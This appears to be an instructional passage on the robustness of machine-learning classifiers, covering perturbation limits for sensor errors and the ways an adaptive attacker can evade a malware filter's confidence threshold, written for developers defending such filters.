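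When a classifier uses several sensors, dividing each reading by its sensor's error bound keeps all the errors within 1 in the l-infinity norm. Adversarial training or TRADES can then use 1 as the perturbation limit. A larger limit would protect against errors that never occur and could reduce ordinary accuracy.

If the sensor rarely comes near its maximum error and occasional mistakes are acceptable, the probability of a wrong answer may be more useful. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (2022) compared this probability with the distance to the nearest change of class on two small data sets. The two measures gave clearly different results, and their agreement depended on the assumed size of the errors. The probability also changed when errors in different features were correlated, so the developer has to measure those correlations.

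### A filter facing an attacker

An attacker can submit any file to a malware filter and needs only one to get through. The share of test files that withstand an attack is a poor measure of this risk, because the attacker can look for the exceptions. An average over all traffic can hide the problem. If attackers send 1% of the files and always succeed, the filter's overall failure rate rises by at most one percentage point.

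A region-wide guarantee helps if the filter can hold uncertain files for inspection. Let "positive" mean malware in the one-dimensional example, and let the filter pass a file only if it is more than 75% confident that the file is harmless. The one-sided bound is 1.10, so no smaller change can turn a file labelled malware into one that passes. But the filter also holds files between −1.10 and 0, which it labels harmless with less confidence, and the guarantee doesn't cover these. A malicious file at −1 needs a change of only about 0.1 to pass. To prevent this, the filter would have to block repeated submissions of slightly altered held files, or people would have to identify the malicious ones before the attacker can adjust them.

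A limit on perturbation size may also be meaningless for a malware filter. An attacker can rewrite a program completely while preserving what it does, and may not start from a file that the filter recognises as malware. The attacker can then use any malicious file that the filter confidently labels harmless, however far it is from the decision boundary. The developer has to search for malicious files that pass the filter, and limit the damage that such a file can do.
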